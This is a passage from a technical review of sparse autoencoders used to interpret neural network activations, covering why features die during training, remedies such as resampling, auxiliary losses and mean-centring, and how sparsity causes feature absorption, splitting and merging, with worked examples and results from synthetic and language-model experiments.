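The saving is positive for any $p$, so a feature that appears on one token in a million is still worth keeping.

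Whether the SAE feature fires depends on the strength of the ground-truth feature, which varies between occurrences. If that strength follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the SAE feature fires on 61% of occurrences at λ = 1, 14% at λ = 4 and 0.7% at λ = 10. If the ground-truth feature appears on one token in 100,000, then at λ = 10 the SAE feature fires less than once in 10 million tokens on average, so it would probably look dead in a sample of that size.

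Frequency also matters when the dictionary is too narrow to represent every direction. The loss is then lowest when the dictionary keeps the directions with the largest savings. Suppose one direction has strength 1 and appears on 1% of inputs, while another has strength 3 and appears on 0.1%. With λ close to zero, their savings are about 0.010 and 0.009, so the common direction is slightly better to keep. At λ = 1, the savings are 0.0025 and 0.00625, so the rare, strong direction is much better to keep.

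An SAE that is too narrow will lack counterparts for some ground-truth features, but narrowness doesn't by itself cause dead features. Gao and colleagues found that the share of dead features grew with the size of the SAE.

### What kills features during training

The penalty is most likely to silence features early in training, when they point in random directions and little of the error lies along any one of them. In 512 dimensions, a random direction typically captures about 1/√512, or 4.4%, of a vector's length. If the error has length 10, about 0.44 of it lies along a typical feature, so any λ above 0.88 pushes that feature's activation down. A trained feature that matches a component of strength 2 can stay active with a λ of almost 4, so a penalty that works for a trained dictionary can silence many features before they learn a useful direction.

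In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained ReLU SAEs on one layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, with λ at 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. They prepared the activations so that no feature was dead at the start, but at λ = 0.1 the share of dead features still rose to about 80% during training. This is the clearest evidence that the penalty itself causes features to die, although they did not analyse how.

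Interference makes rare features more vulnerable to the penalty. Feature directions overlap in practice, so a feature can fire weakly on inputs where its concept is absent. For example, suppose λ = 0.2 and a feature of strength 1 belongs on one input in 1,000. Firing correctly lowers the average loss by 0.00081. If interference also gives the feature an activation of 0.01 on all the other inputs, those false positives add about 0.0021 to the average loss, nearly all from the penalty.

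A slightly lower bias would remove the false positives with little harm. But 999 inputs in 1,000 push the bias down and only one pushes it up, so a large or noisy update can lower it too far and permanently silence the feature. This explanation fits what Bricken and colleagues found, which was that more features died with high learning rates and small batches. More also died when they repeated data or trained for longer.

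Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that overlap between feature directions is a main cause of dead features. When directions overlap heavily, a small change in the input can change which features give the best reconstruction, and a single-layer encoder has difficulty tracking these changes. They generated data from 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions, with 16 active at a time, and controlled the overlap by mixing a shared component into every direction. TopK SAEs had few dead features without the shared component, but 97.7% of features were dead when the average cosine similarity between directions was about 0.9, an extreme level of overlap.

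### Features that are dead before training

With identical settings, SAEs had almost no dead features on GPT-2 and 72% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. Simon and colleagues trace the difference to activation outliers, which here means entries of the activation vector that are large on every input. At the start of training the biases are zero, so a feature's pre-activation is the sum of a constant and a part that varies with the input:

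$$z_i = \mathbf{w}_i\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu}),$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average activation vector. Suppose one entry is always about 1,000 and the others vary by about 1. A feature with a weight of 0.01 on the large entry gets a constant of +10 and fires on everything. With a weight of −0.01 it gets −10 and never fires.

Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem by $\gamma = \|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|/\|\boldsymbol{\sigma}\|$, where $\boldsymbol{\sigma}$ lists the standard deviations of the entries. (This γ is unrelated to the reconstruction bias of the previous section.) If the varying part follows a normal distribution, the share of features that ReLU silences from the start is

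$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad C = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right).$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and $N$ is the number of inputs checked. $C$ is roughly how many standard deviations the most extreme input reaches, and equals 4.26 for 100,000 inputs. As γ grows, the share approaches one half, because half of all random directions point away from the average.

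TopK leaves more features dead, because a feature also has to rank among the top $k$ of $n$. The share of dead features is approximately $\Phi(t_k - C/\gamma)$, with $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1-k/n)$. For $k$ = 64, $n$ = 8,192 and γ = 15, this gives 98%, which matches the share at the start in AlphaFold3 and in layer 9 of the protein model ESM3, both with γ of about 15. Across 454 layers of language, vision, protein and genomic models, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with ReLU deaths at the start and 0.89 with TopK deaths.

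Features whose pre-activations are always negative can become active again only as the shared offset approaches the average vector. In synthetic tests with γ of 5 or less, the offset reached about 99% of the average within 200,000 training steps. With γ of 30 or more, it reached only 50–70% after 2 million steps.

Mean-centring, which sets the offset to the centre of the activations before training, is a much faster remedy. On ESM3, where 83% of features had been dead at the start, it left almost none dead. On AlphaFold3, it left fewer than 5% dead, down from 98%. Centring was not enough for Evo1, a genomic model in which four of 4,096 directions hold 99% of the variance. Even with centring, 73% of features were dead at the start, because only features aligned with those four directions could enter the top $k$.

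Centring also improved concept coverage. Simon and colleagues tested 187 known protein concepts on TopK SAEs trained on layer 24 of ESM3, with $k$ = 16 throughout. They counted a concept as covered if at least one feature predicted it with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) above 0.7.

| Width | Concepts covered without centring | Concepts covered with centring |
|---|---|---|
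| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The smallest centred SAE covered more concepts than the largest uncentred one at the same L0. This suggests that some of the features that die would have been useful, since preventing deaths should not otherwise have helped this much. But the number of live features cannot fully explain coverage. Normalising each activation vector separately cut deaths on this layer from about 75% to about 20%, yet the resulting SAE covered fewer concepts than the one with no preprocessing.

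### How the definition changes the count

The number of features counted as dead depends on how many inputs researchers check. A feature that fires on a fraction $q$ of inputs has a probability of about $e^{-qN}$ of never firing on $N$ independent inputs. Simon and colleagues check 100,000 held-out examples, and Gao and colleagues use a window of 10 million tokens. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) uses 5 million activation vectors from the weather model GraphCast. Bricken and colleagues look back over 12,500 training steps of 8,192 vectors each, or about 102 million vectors. The table gives the probability that a working feature would look dead under each definition.

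| Inputs checked | Fires once in 100,000 | Fires once in a million | Fires once in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 5 million | about 0 | 0.7% | 61% |
| 10 million | about 0 | under 0.01% | 37% |
| 102 million | about 0 | about 0 | under 0.01% |

Simon and colleagues chose 100,000 because their counts levelled off around there, which suggests that few of their features were much rarer. Other SAEs have many very rare features. When Neel Nanda replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues on another one-layer model, he found no dead features, but more than half fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare features had the same encoder direction, and on one input 95% of them fired together, so they functioned as very few features even though each counted as live.

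Bricken and colleagues found that almost none of their ultra-rare features were interpretable, and that more of them died with longer training. So the number of dead features can rise because useless features are dying. A minimum firing rate would exclude these features in many SAEs. But in wide SAEs with a large λ, their firing rates overlap with those of ordinary features, so the minimum would also exclude some useful ones.

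Researchers can also require a minimum activation before they count a feature as firing, but this makes the number of live features depend more heavily on λ. Because of shrinkage, a feature whose greatest strength is 1 has a peak activation of 0.6 when λ = 0.8 and 0.4 when λ = 1.2. With a minimum of 0.5, the feature would count as live at λ = 0.8 and dead at λ = 1.2, although it fires in both SAEs.

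### How researchers revive features

Bricken and colleagues used resampling, which gives dead features a new starting point. They did this four times, at steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 of a run of a million steps:

1. They identified the features that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps.
2. They measured the SAE's loss on 819,200 random inputs.
3. For each dead feature, they drew one of these inputs with a probability proportional to the square of its loss, which favoured inputs that the SAE reconstructed badly.
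4. They pointed the feature's decoder direction and encoder row at that input, set its bias to zero and cleared the optimiser's memory of it.

Each new encoder row started at only a fifth of the average length of the live rows, so that its feature would fire weakly at first and disturb the others less. Resampling lowered the total loss and produced more features that were probably interpretable, but it caused sudden spikes in the loss.

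Gao and colleagues used an auxiliary loss instead, known as AuxK. It trains dead features to reconstruct the error that the live ones leave:

$$\mathcal{L} + \alpha\,\|\mathbf{e}-\hat{\mathbf{e}}\|_2^2, \qquad \mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}.$$

The estimate $\hat{\mathbf{e}}$ comes from the dead features with the largest pre-activations, typically 512, and α is usually 1/32. This gives dead features a gradient and increases computation by about 10%. Gao and colleagues also initialized each encoder row parallel to its decoder direction. With both measures, only 7% of features were dead in an SAE with 16 million features trained on GPT-4.

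Later studies show that an auxiliary loss can greatly reduce the number of dead features. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), 54–69% of features were dead in standard SAEs trained without one on Gemma-2-2B, and 61–83% on Qwen3-8B, while SAEs trained with one had almost no dead features. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports at most 3 dead features out of 16,384 at its recorded checkpoints. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) extends the idea to features that fire too rarely but are not yet dead.

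The version of AuxK that Simon and colleagues tested gives no gradient to a feature whose pre-activation is always negative, because it applies ReLU to the dead features first. It mainly helps features that have positive pre-activations but never reach the top $k$, by keeping those pre-activations from drifting below zero. On layer 24 of ESM3, AuxK lowered the share of dead features from about 75% to 25%, while centring brought it close to zero.

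Warm-up helps keep the penalty from killing features early in training. Training starts with a very small λ and raises it gradually, so features' directions have time to become useful before the full penalty applies. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, found no problem with dead features in L1 SAEs as long as λ rose linearly at the start.

### Whether λ still determines the number of live features

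With the right remedies, researchers can vary sparsity widely without losing many features. Gao and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 small with λ from 0.0017 to 0.017, resampled four times, and generally found few dead features. *Aligned Training* (2026) shows the same with a different remedy, which corrects a mismatch between encoder and decoder directions. On Pythia-160M, at most about 73% of features were live when the SAEs were trained with only a variant of the L1 penalty that moves gradually closer to L0 during training. With the correction added, almost all features were live at every sparsity level tested.

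In SAEs trained on GraphCast, AuxK weakened but did not remove the link between sparsity and dead features. MacMillan and Ouellette used AuxK to train TopK SAEs with $k$ from 16 to 256 and widths from 2,048 to 16,384, and tracked the share of live features during training. Sparser SAEs took much longer to revive their dead features, especially when the dictionary was wide, and some never revived them all. The amount of data needed to reach 90% live features roughly followed a power law in $k$. A sparse SAE may therefore have fewer live features than a denser one partly because it was not trained for long enough.

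In their λ sweeps, Simon and colleagues tried ghost gradients, an earlier method that gives inactive features an artificial training signal. The method helped only partly, and only on some models.

Sparser SAEs do not always have more dead features when training does nothing to prevent or revive them. Chaudhry and colleagues trained TopK SAEs without resampling or an auxiliary loss. On Pythia-70M, 2.3% of features were dead at an L0 of 16, 13.9% at 32 and 12.0% at 128. But on Llama-3.1-8B, where the SAEs had 131,072 features, 88% were dead at an L0 of 32 and about 80% at both 64 and 128.

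The link between λ and the live count therefore results largely from how researchers train the SAE. The live count affects what a fall in L0 means. Halving L0 also halves how often the average live feature fires if remedies keep every feature live, but that average stays the same if half the features die as well.

### Concentration is a different problem

An SAE can have many live features and still do most of its work with a few. To measure this, researchers add up each feature's activations over a dataset and compare the totals. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, summarises the comparison. With the totals sorted from smallest, $m_1$, to largest, $m_n$, it is

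$$G = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n}(2j-n-1)\,m_j}{n\sum_{j=1}^{n} m_j}.$$

It is 0 if every feature has the same total and close to 1 if a single feature out of many has everything.

Chaudhry and colleagues compared TopK with their own design, the adaptive elastic net, which gives each feature its own L1 weight and adds a penalty on squared activations. The table shows their results for SAEs with 4,096 features on Pythia-70M, at an L0 near 128.

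| | TopK | Adaptive elastic net |
|---|---|---|
| Dead features | 12.0% | 3.1% |
| Activation in the top 10% of features | 86.1% | 48.2% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.903 | 0.670 |
| Explained variance | 90.4% | 85.4% |

In the TopK SAE, 88% of features were live, but about 410 features carried most of the activation. Chaudhry and colleagues describe these dominant features as highly redundant, meaning that many point in nearly the same direction. Their evidence on Pythia is weak. At an L0 of 32, the most similar pair of TopK features had a cosine similarity of 0.99, but that is only one pair. At the 90th percentile of their similarity measure, TopK features overlapped less than elastic-net features (0.33 against 0.63). The evidence is stronger on Llama-3.1-8B, where the 90th percentile at an L0 near 128 was 0.44 for TopK and 0.22 for the elastic net.

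An even spread isn't necessarily better. Splitting an activation of 2 equally between two identical features leaves the L1 penalty unchanged but halves the sum of squares, from 4 to 2. The squared penalty can therefore lower the Gini coefficient by dividing one direction among near-duplicate features, which may explain the greater overlap on Pythia.

Concentrating activation in a few features doesn't make those features specific either. In their preliminary L1 SAEs on GraphCast, MacMillan and Ouellette found a small set of features that fired on every example. The activation outliers that Simon and colleagues studied have a similar effect, because features aligned with the average vector start out firing on everything. Such features can account for most of the activation without indicating which concept is present. By contrast, the Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues examined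 is highly specific, but Arabic is rare in the data, so the feature rarely adds to its total activation.

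## How sparsity changes what a feature responds to

Sparsity makes features specific when the causes behind an input mostly occur separately. When causes occur together, the sparsest encoding often has a feature for the combination, and the feature for the general concept stops firing in those cases. In experiments on synthetic data, features also mix several concepts when L0 is well below or well above the number of causes present.

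### The argument for specific features

The argument depends on the assumption that only a few of many possible causes contribute to each activation vector, and that each cause adds its own direction. If so, having one feature per cause seems to reconstruct the vectors with the fewest active features.

Suppose causes A and B have perpendicular directions and strength 1, and never occur together. If one feature is aligned with each cause, reconstructing any input takes a single activation of 1. The L1 penalty is lower for these features than for ones at 45 degrees, which need more total activation. The aligned features are also fully specific and fully sensitive, because each one fires when, and only when, its cause is present.

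The result changes when A and B can occur together. The vector A + B has length √2, so a single feature pointing along it needs an activation of only 1.41, while separate features for A and B need 2 in total. A wide SAE can therefore lower its penalty by adding a third feature for the combination. If A and B are independent and each appears on a share $p$ of inputs, the third feature lowers the average L1 by about $0.59p^2$. This reduction is 0.00006 for causes that appear on 1% of inputs and 0.05 for causes that appear on 30%, so the incentive is much stronger for common causes than for rare ones. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) calls this feature composition and gives the example of a single feature for "red triangle" in place of one for "red" and one for "triangle".

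### When one concept implies another

The incentive is strongest when B never occurs without A. For example, A could be any word that starts with S, and B the word "short". The table compares two codes for this case, both with two features and perfect reconstruction.

| Input | Separate features: A, B | L1 | A feature and joint feature: A, (A+B)/√2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
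| A and B | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 1.41 | 1.41 |

The second input has length 1.41, so no code for it can have an L1 below 1.41. A one-layer encoder can compute the lower-L1 code exactly. The A feature's encoder row is A − B, which gives 1 on A alone and 0 when B is also present.

In the sparser code, the A feature fires only when A is present without B. Its specificity is still perfect, since A is present every time it fires, but its sensitivity has dropped because it misses every input that contains B. If A appears on 25% of inputs and B on 5%, the A feature fires on only 80% of the inputs that contain A. The joint feature fires exactly when B is present, although half of what it adds to the reconstruction is A.

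Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect absorption and proved that it lowers the loss. They consider a gradual version, in which the B feature takes over a share δ of A's direction and the A feature weakens to match. Reconstruction stays perfect throughout. Their proof lets directions grow longer than 1, so the L1 cost of an input with both concepts falls from 2 to 1. If every direction has length 1, the cost is

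$$1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

which falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1. Every small step towards absorption lowers the loss, so gradient descent can get there without first making anything worse.

They confirmed this with a small experiment. They planted four perpendicular ground-truth features in 50 dimensions and trained an SAE with four features and an L1 penalty. When the ground-truth features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one occurred only alongside another, the SAE learned the absorbed code for that pair and still recovered the other two.

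Dropping the L1 penalty doesn't prevent absorption, because absorption lowers L0 too. If A occurs in 25% of inputs and B in 5%, absorption lowers the average number of active features from 0.30 to 0.25. A TopK SAE can use the freed slot for another feature and reconstruct better. Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern with BatchTopK, a variant that keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so inputs can use different numbers of features as long as the average is k.

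### Absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model by studying how SAE features represent the first letter of a word. They used Google's Gemma-2-2B and SAEs for it from the published Gemma Scope collection, each with about 16,000 or 65,000 features. First letters are convenient because the right answer is known for every token. As a reference, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers fitted to labelled activations.

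One SAE at layer 3, with an L0 of 59, has a feature that looks like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", but a feature for variants of that word does. The "short" feature's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's S direction, about a fifth of the S feature's, but the "short" feature fires about five times as strongly as the S feature, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

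The language model relies on the S direction in the "short" feature. Setting this feature to zero affected the model's answer about the first letter far more than zeroing any other feature did. After Chanin and colleagues removed the S direction from the feature, zeroing the feature no longer had a significant effect.

They then defined the absorption rate as the share of tokens, among those the probe classifies correctly, on which none of the SAE's features for that letter activate and one other feature, partly aligned with the probe, has clearly the largest effect on the model's answer. The rate was higher in sparser and wider SAEs. L1 SAEs on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B also showed absorption, as did TopK SAEs on Llama.

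The rate probably underestimates the problem, because it leaves out cases where the letter feature fires weakly or where several features absorb it together. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to another position in the text.

In the two-concept calculation, any positive λ favours complete absorption, so the calculation doesn't explain why sparser SAEs absorb more. Experiments on less regular synthetic data suggest a reason. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of A vary, the A feature fired at 0.22 on inputs with both concepts at strength 1, and didn't fire when A's strength dropped to 0.75. The joint feature reconstructs A and B in a fixed ratio, so the A feature has to correct for differences from that ratio. When B occurred without A 5% of the time, the A feature fired at 0.67 on inputs with both. Complete absorption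 worsens reconstruction under these conditions, and with a larger λ the gain in sparsity can probably outweigh a larger error.

The sparser Gemma Scope SAEs also had first-letter features with higher specificity and lower sensitivity, as the calculation predicts.

### Splitting and merging

Absorption leaves a general feature with exceptions. In feature splitting, which Bricken and colleagues described in 2023, specific features replace the general one entirely. Suppose A always occurs with B, C or D, just as every punctuation mark is a comma, a full stop or some other mark. If an SAE has joint features for A + B, A + C and A + D, adding a general A feature would not lower the loss on any input. A narrower SAE has too few features for all three combinations and keeps the general one, so splitting appears as width grows.

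Each new feature can be both specific and sensitive, but to a narrower concept. Their directions still contain A, and any two have a cosine similarity of 0.5 if B, C and D are perpendicular and equally strong.

Chanin and colleagues found a simple split in one Gemma Scope SAE, where one feature responds to words starting with a lower-case "l" and another to words starting with a capital "L". They don't consider such splits a serious problem, because both features are easy to find. Bussmann and colleagues are more concerned, since the language model may use the general concept that the dictionary now lacks. They cite Patrick Leask and others, who doubled the width of an SAE and found that only a third of the features in the larger one represented new concepts. The rest covered much the same concepts as the smaller SAE, but more sparsely.

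Merging instead happens when an SAE can't use enough features to represent everything in an input. One feature's direction then becomes a compromise between concepts that also occur apart. Suppose A occurs alone on 10% of inputs, B alone on 10%, and both together on 10%. The SAE has two features but can use only one per input. If one feature represents A and the other represents B, the SAE reconstructs single concepts perfectly and has a squared error of 1 on inputs with both, for an average of 0.10.

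Now tilt the A feature towards B by an angle θ and leave the B feature alone. The average error becomes

$$0.1\,\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1-\sin 2\theta).$$

The best angle is about 32 degrees, where the average error is 0.038. At that angle, the error on A alone rises from 0 to 0.28, but the error on inputs with both falls from 1 to 0.11. Some tilt always helps, because for small angles the added error grows in proportion to θ² while the reduction grows in proportion to θ.

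Absorption keeps reconstruction perfect and reduces the sensitivity of the general feature. Merging makes reconstruction of A alone less accurate but reduces the error elsewhere. Merging can also reduce specificity, because an encoder row that contains some of B responds to B. In this example, the tilted feature has a pre-activation of 0.53 on B alone, so it would fire there if the SAE could use a second feature.

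### When L0 is too low

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) proves that this pressure towards merging is general in TopK SAEs that use the same directions for encoding and decoding and have no biases. If k is sometimes smaller than the number of ground-truth features present, the SAE with the correct directions is not a local minimum of the squared error, so training moves away from it even if it starts there.

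The first experiment used five perpendicular ground-truth features, each present on 40% of inputs, so an average input contained two. The first feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. Another SAE started at the correct solution but had an L0 of 1.8. Its learned features for the other four each acquired some of the first feature's direction.

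With a correlation of −0.4, the four features acquired a negative amount of the shared direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's example is a French poetry feature that contains a negative component of Harry Potter, because the two rarely occur together. Their proof leaves out biases, so it only produces positive mixing. The negative mixing probably comes from the SAE's offset, which adds the average amount of the shared feature to every reconstruction. A feature that tends to be active when the shared one is absent can then lower the error by subtracting some of it. The offset would also explain why uncorrelated features didn't mix in the experiments, although the proof implies that they should.

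The second experiment had 50 correlated ground-truth features in 100 dimensions, with 11 present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered them exactly. At an L0 of 18, some of its features were mixtures, but many were still correct. At an L0 of 5, all of its features were affected, and those for the most common ground-truth features were affected most.

This result undermines the sparsity-reconstruction frontier as a measure of SAE quality. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an SAE directly from the 50 ground-truth features and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, while the trained SAE with the wrong features had an error of 2.73. The correct SAE would therefore rank below the wrong one on a frontier plot, and the same was true at every L0 they tested below 11.

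Absorption creates a similar bias even when enough features are active. In the earlier example, the absorbed code has the same reconstruction error as the correct one but a lower L0, so it also looks better on a frontier plot.

If L0 is too low early in training, raising it later can also fail to correct the features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso began with an L0 of 20 and gradually lowered it to 11, the SAE still learned the correct features. When they began with an L0 of 2 and raised it to 11, many features stayed wrong. Besides preventing dead features, this is another reason to start training with a small λ and raise it.

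In practice, nobody knows how many causes are present in a real model's activations, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating the right L0 from how similar the decoder directions are to one another.

### Sweeping λ when the answer is known

The earliest of these experiments was more encouraging. In their 2022 interim report, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge built synthetic data from 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, with about five present per input and some pairs more likely to occur together. They trained SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty, and measured recovery by taking each ground-truth feature's highest cosine similarity with any SAE feature and averaging these values. Recovery was good for L1 coefficients λ from about 0.03 to 0.3, and for dictionaries from 512 features to about eight times as many. The method gave less clear results on a small language model. *Replication Conjecture's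 Sparse Coding in Toy Models* later reproduced the synthetic results.

The tenfold range suggests that λ needs no fine tuning when features are well separated. Later sweeps on more crowded data show larger effects.

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a small network to compress 32 ground-truth features into 8 dimensions. The network kept 22 of them. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 features on the compressed vectors, and counted a ground-truth feature as recovered if its absolute cosine similarity with some SAE feature was at least 0.90. The table gives averages over three runs.

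| λ | L0 | Squared error | Share of the 22 recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
| 0.01 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 23% |
| 0.03 | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 27% |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |

In this sweep, the sparsest SAEs had the best directions and the worst reconstruction. TopK SAEs showed the same trend, recovering 11% of the features at k = 13 and 100% at k = 4. This is consistent with *Sparse but Wrong*, because an average input contained only 1.6 of the 32 ground-truth features. Every SAE in the table therefore had an L0 that was too high, and lowering it brought it closer to the true value.

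The size of the trend is uncertain, though, because training details can evidently affect recovery as much as sparsity does. When Bal retrained the k = 13 SAE with settings that made the computation exactly repeatable, the SAE recovered 18 of the 22 features (82%), compared with 11% in the sweep.

In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) found a peak instead of a steady improvement. The study follows an experimental design from a research agenda by Lionel Levine. It uses 256 ground-truth features in 64 dimensions, with strengths between 1 and 2, some of which occur only alongside a parent feature. Plascencia trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty 20 times under each of ten settings. The table shows the five settings that differ only in λ. In these five, each SAE had 256 features, half of the ground-truth features belonged to parent-child pairs,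 and each input contained about six ground-truth features.

| λ | L0 | Median best cosine similarity | Ground-truth features with a match of at least 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 80 | 0.472 | 2.2 |
| 0.0003 | 75 | 0.512 | 9.6 |
| 0.001 | 78 | 0.572 | 15.4 |
| 0.003 | 115 | 0.727 | 23.1 |
| 0.01 | 122 | 0.584 | 0.0 |

Alignment was best at λ = 0.003 and fell at 0.01. None of the 200 SAEs recovered the full dictionary, which required a separate match of at least 0.95 for every ground-truth feature. None merged a parent and child feature under the study's strict definition, even when every ground-truth feature belonged to a parent-child pair. Reconstruction was still nearly perfect. Plascencia calls this outcome the diffuse phase.

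Training for twice as many updates at λ = 0.003 raised the median similarity only from 0.727 to 0.729. Plascencia also trained another 3,300 SAEs with ordinary minibatches, covering all 165 settings in the design, and again found no full recovery and no merging. A third of those SAEs had only 128 features and couldn't have recovered all 256. Width made more difference than nesting did. At λ = 0.001, doubling the SAE to 512 features raised the median similarity from 0.572 to 0.712.

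### Why the experiments disagree

At λ = 0.01, L0 was higher than at any smaller λ and about 20 times the true value, so the fall there is not evidence that the SAEs had become too sparse. L0 was too high in all of Plascencia's SAEs, and the L1 penalty never brought it close to the true value. The main result of *Sparse but Wrong*, however, is about L0 being too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used BatchTopK, which let them set L0 to the true value directly.

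A ReLU SAE can copy its input without finding any ground-truth features. For example, 128 features that point in both directions along 64 perpendicular axes can reproduce any 64-dimensional vector exactly, with about half of them active each time. Plascencia's SAEs had 45–48% of their features active at the two largest values of λ, which resembles this solution.

The correct code would have a lower penalty, but a one-layer encoder has trouble computing it when feature directions are crowded. If $s$ features of similar strength are present in $d$ dimensions and their directions are random, they shift the encoder's reading of any other feature by roughly $\sqrt{s/d}$ times a typical strength. The shift is about 0.14 of a typical strength in the 2022 experiment by Sharkey and colleagues and 0.31 to 0.35 for most settings in Plascencia's. It is zero in the main experiments of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso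 because the directions were perpendicular.

Plascencia suggests several of these differences as possible explanations, including the number of features present at once, the plain L1 design and the strict test for recovery, but didn't test them separately. The cause of the fall at λ = 0.01 is also unclear. Plascencia notes that it is consistent with shrinkage, but this loss multiplies the squared error by ½, so the one-feature formula predicts that strengths of 1 to 2 would fall by only λ, or 0.01. That seems too small to explain the drop.

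Experiments on synthetic data can show that a failure is possible and identify conditions that produce it, because the right answer is known. But they can't measure how often the failure occurs in a real model, where the number of causes, their correlations and the crowding of their directions are unknown. They also assume that every cause adds a fixed direction, which may not hold for everything a model represents. Of the effects described here, absorption has the strongest evidence, because Chanin and colleagues also found it in language models and checked that the models use the absorbed direction.

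### Features that match but never fire

An SAE feature's decoder direction can match a ground-truth feature even if the SAE feature responds to the wrong thing, because the encoder determines when it fires. Bal tested for this by presenting each ground-truth feature on its own and checking whether the best-matching SAE feature fired.

In the best TopK SAE, with k = 4, all 22 ground-truth features had a match, but two of the matches never fired. Each of those two had a cosine similarity above 0.999 to its ground-truth feature. In the repeatable run with k = 13, three of the 18 recovered features had a match that never fired.

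Two pairs of ground-truth features caused the two failures in the better SAE. The compression network had placed the members of each pair in almost exactly opposite directions, and the SAE learned one feature for each shared axis. Bal's measure ignored the sign, so it counted that feature as a match for both members of the pair, but ReLU let the feature fire for only one of them.

This looks like absorption, since a feature seems to represent something but doesn't activate when that thing is present. But it doesn't require one concept to imply another, and better training didn't remove it. Bal found that these features could still change the model's output when pushed in the opposite direction, so tests of what a feature responds to should be separate from tests of its effect on the model.

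### Keeping general features with Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues argue that absorption and splitting result from the training objective, and that a different objective can reduce them. Their Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, puts the features in a fixed order and requires several initial segments of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}} \Big\|\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d - \sum_{i\le m} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\Big\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}.$$

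The set $\mathcal{M}$ contains the segment sizes, which for Gemma-2-2B were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 features. The last term is the auxiliary loss for dead features.

The two-concept example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the first segment contains only the A feature. On an input with both A and B, that segment leaves an error of 1 if the A feature fires normally, but 2 if the joint feature has absorbed this case and the A feature is inactive. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the error on each such input, while it would reduce an L1 penalty on the full code by only 0.59λ.

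In a synthetic test with a tree of 20 ground-truth features, the standard SAE's parent features did not activate when a child was present, while the Matryoshka SAE's still did. The comparison wasn't entirely even, because the researchers adjusted the Matryoshka SAE's penalty during training to reach the true L0 and list no such adjustment for the standard SAE.

An example of width leading to absorption comes from a small language model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 features, one feature fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature did not fire on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features had features for both names and a general feature that still fired on them.

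The results on Gemma-2-2B show how much reconstruction this costs. Both SAEs in the table have 65,536 features and an L0 of 40.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAE fell slightly below the sparsity-reconstruction frontier but had far fewer gaps in its general features. At higher L0, it harmed the language model's predictions about as little as the BatchTopK SAE did. Training it with five segments took about 50% longer. A language model's descriptions of the features predicted their activity about equally well for both designs, so this test largely failed to detect the difference in absorption.

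Nesting may bring back some merging, because the first segment is a narrow dictionary that must reconstruct the input by itself. In the two-concept example, tilting the A feature slightly towards B would lower the first segment's error. In the synthetic test, the Matryoshka SAE's features still overlapped slightly with the wrong ground-truth features, which is consistent with this explanation. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful features across training runs or sparsity levels.

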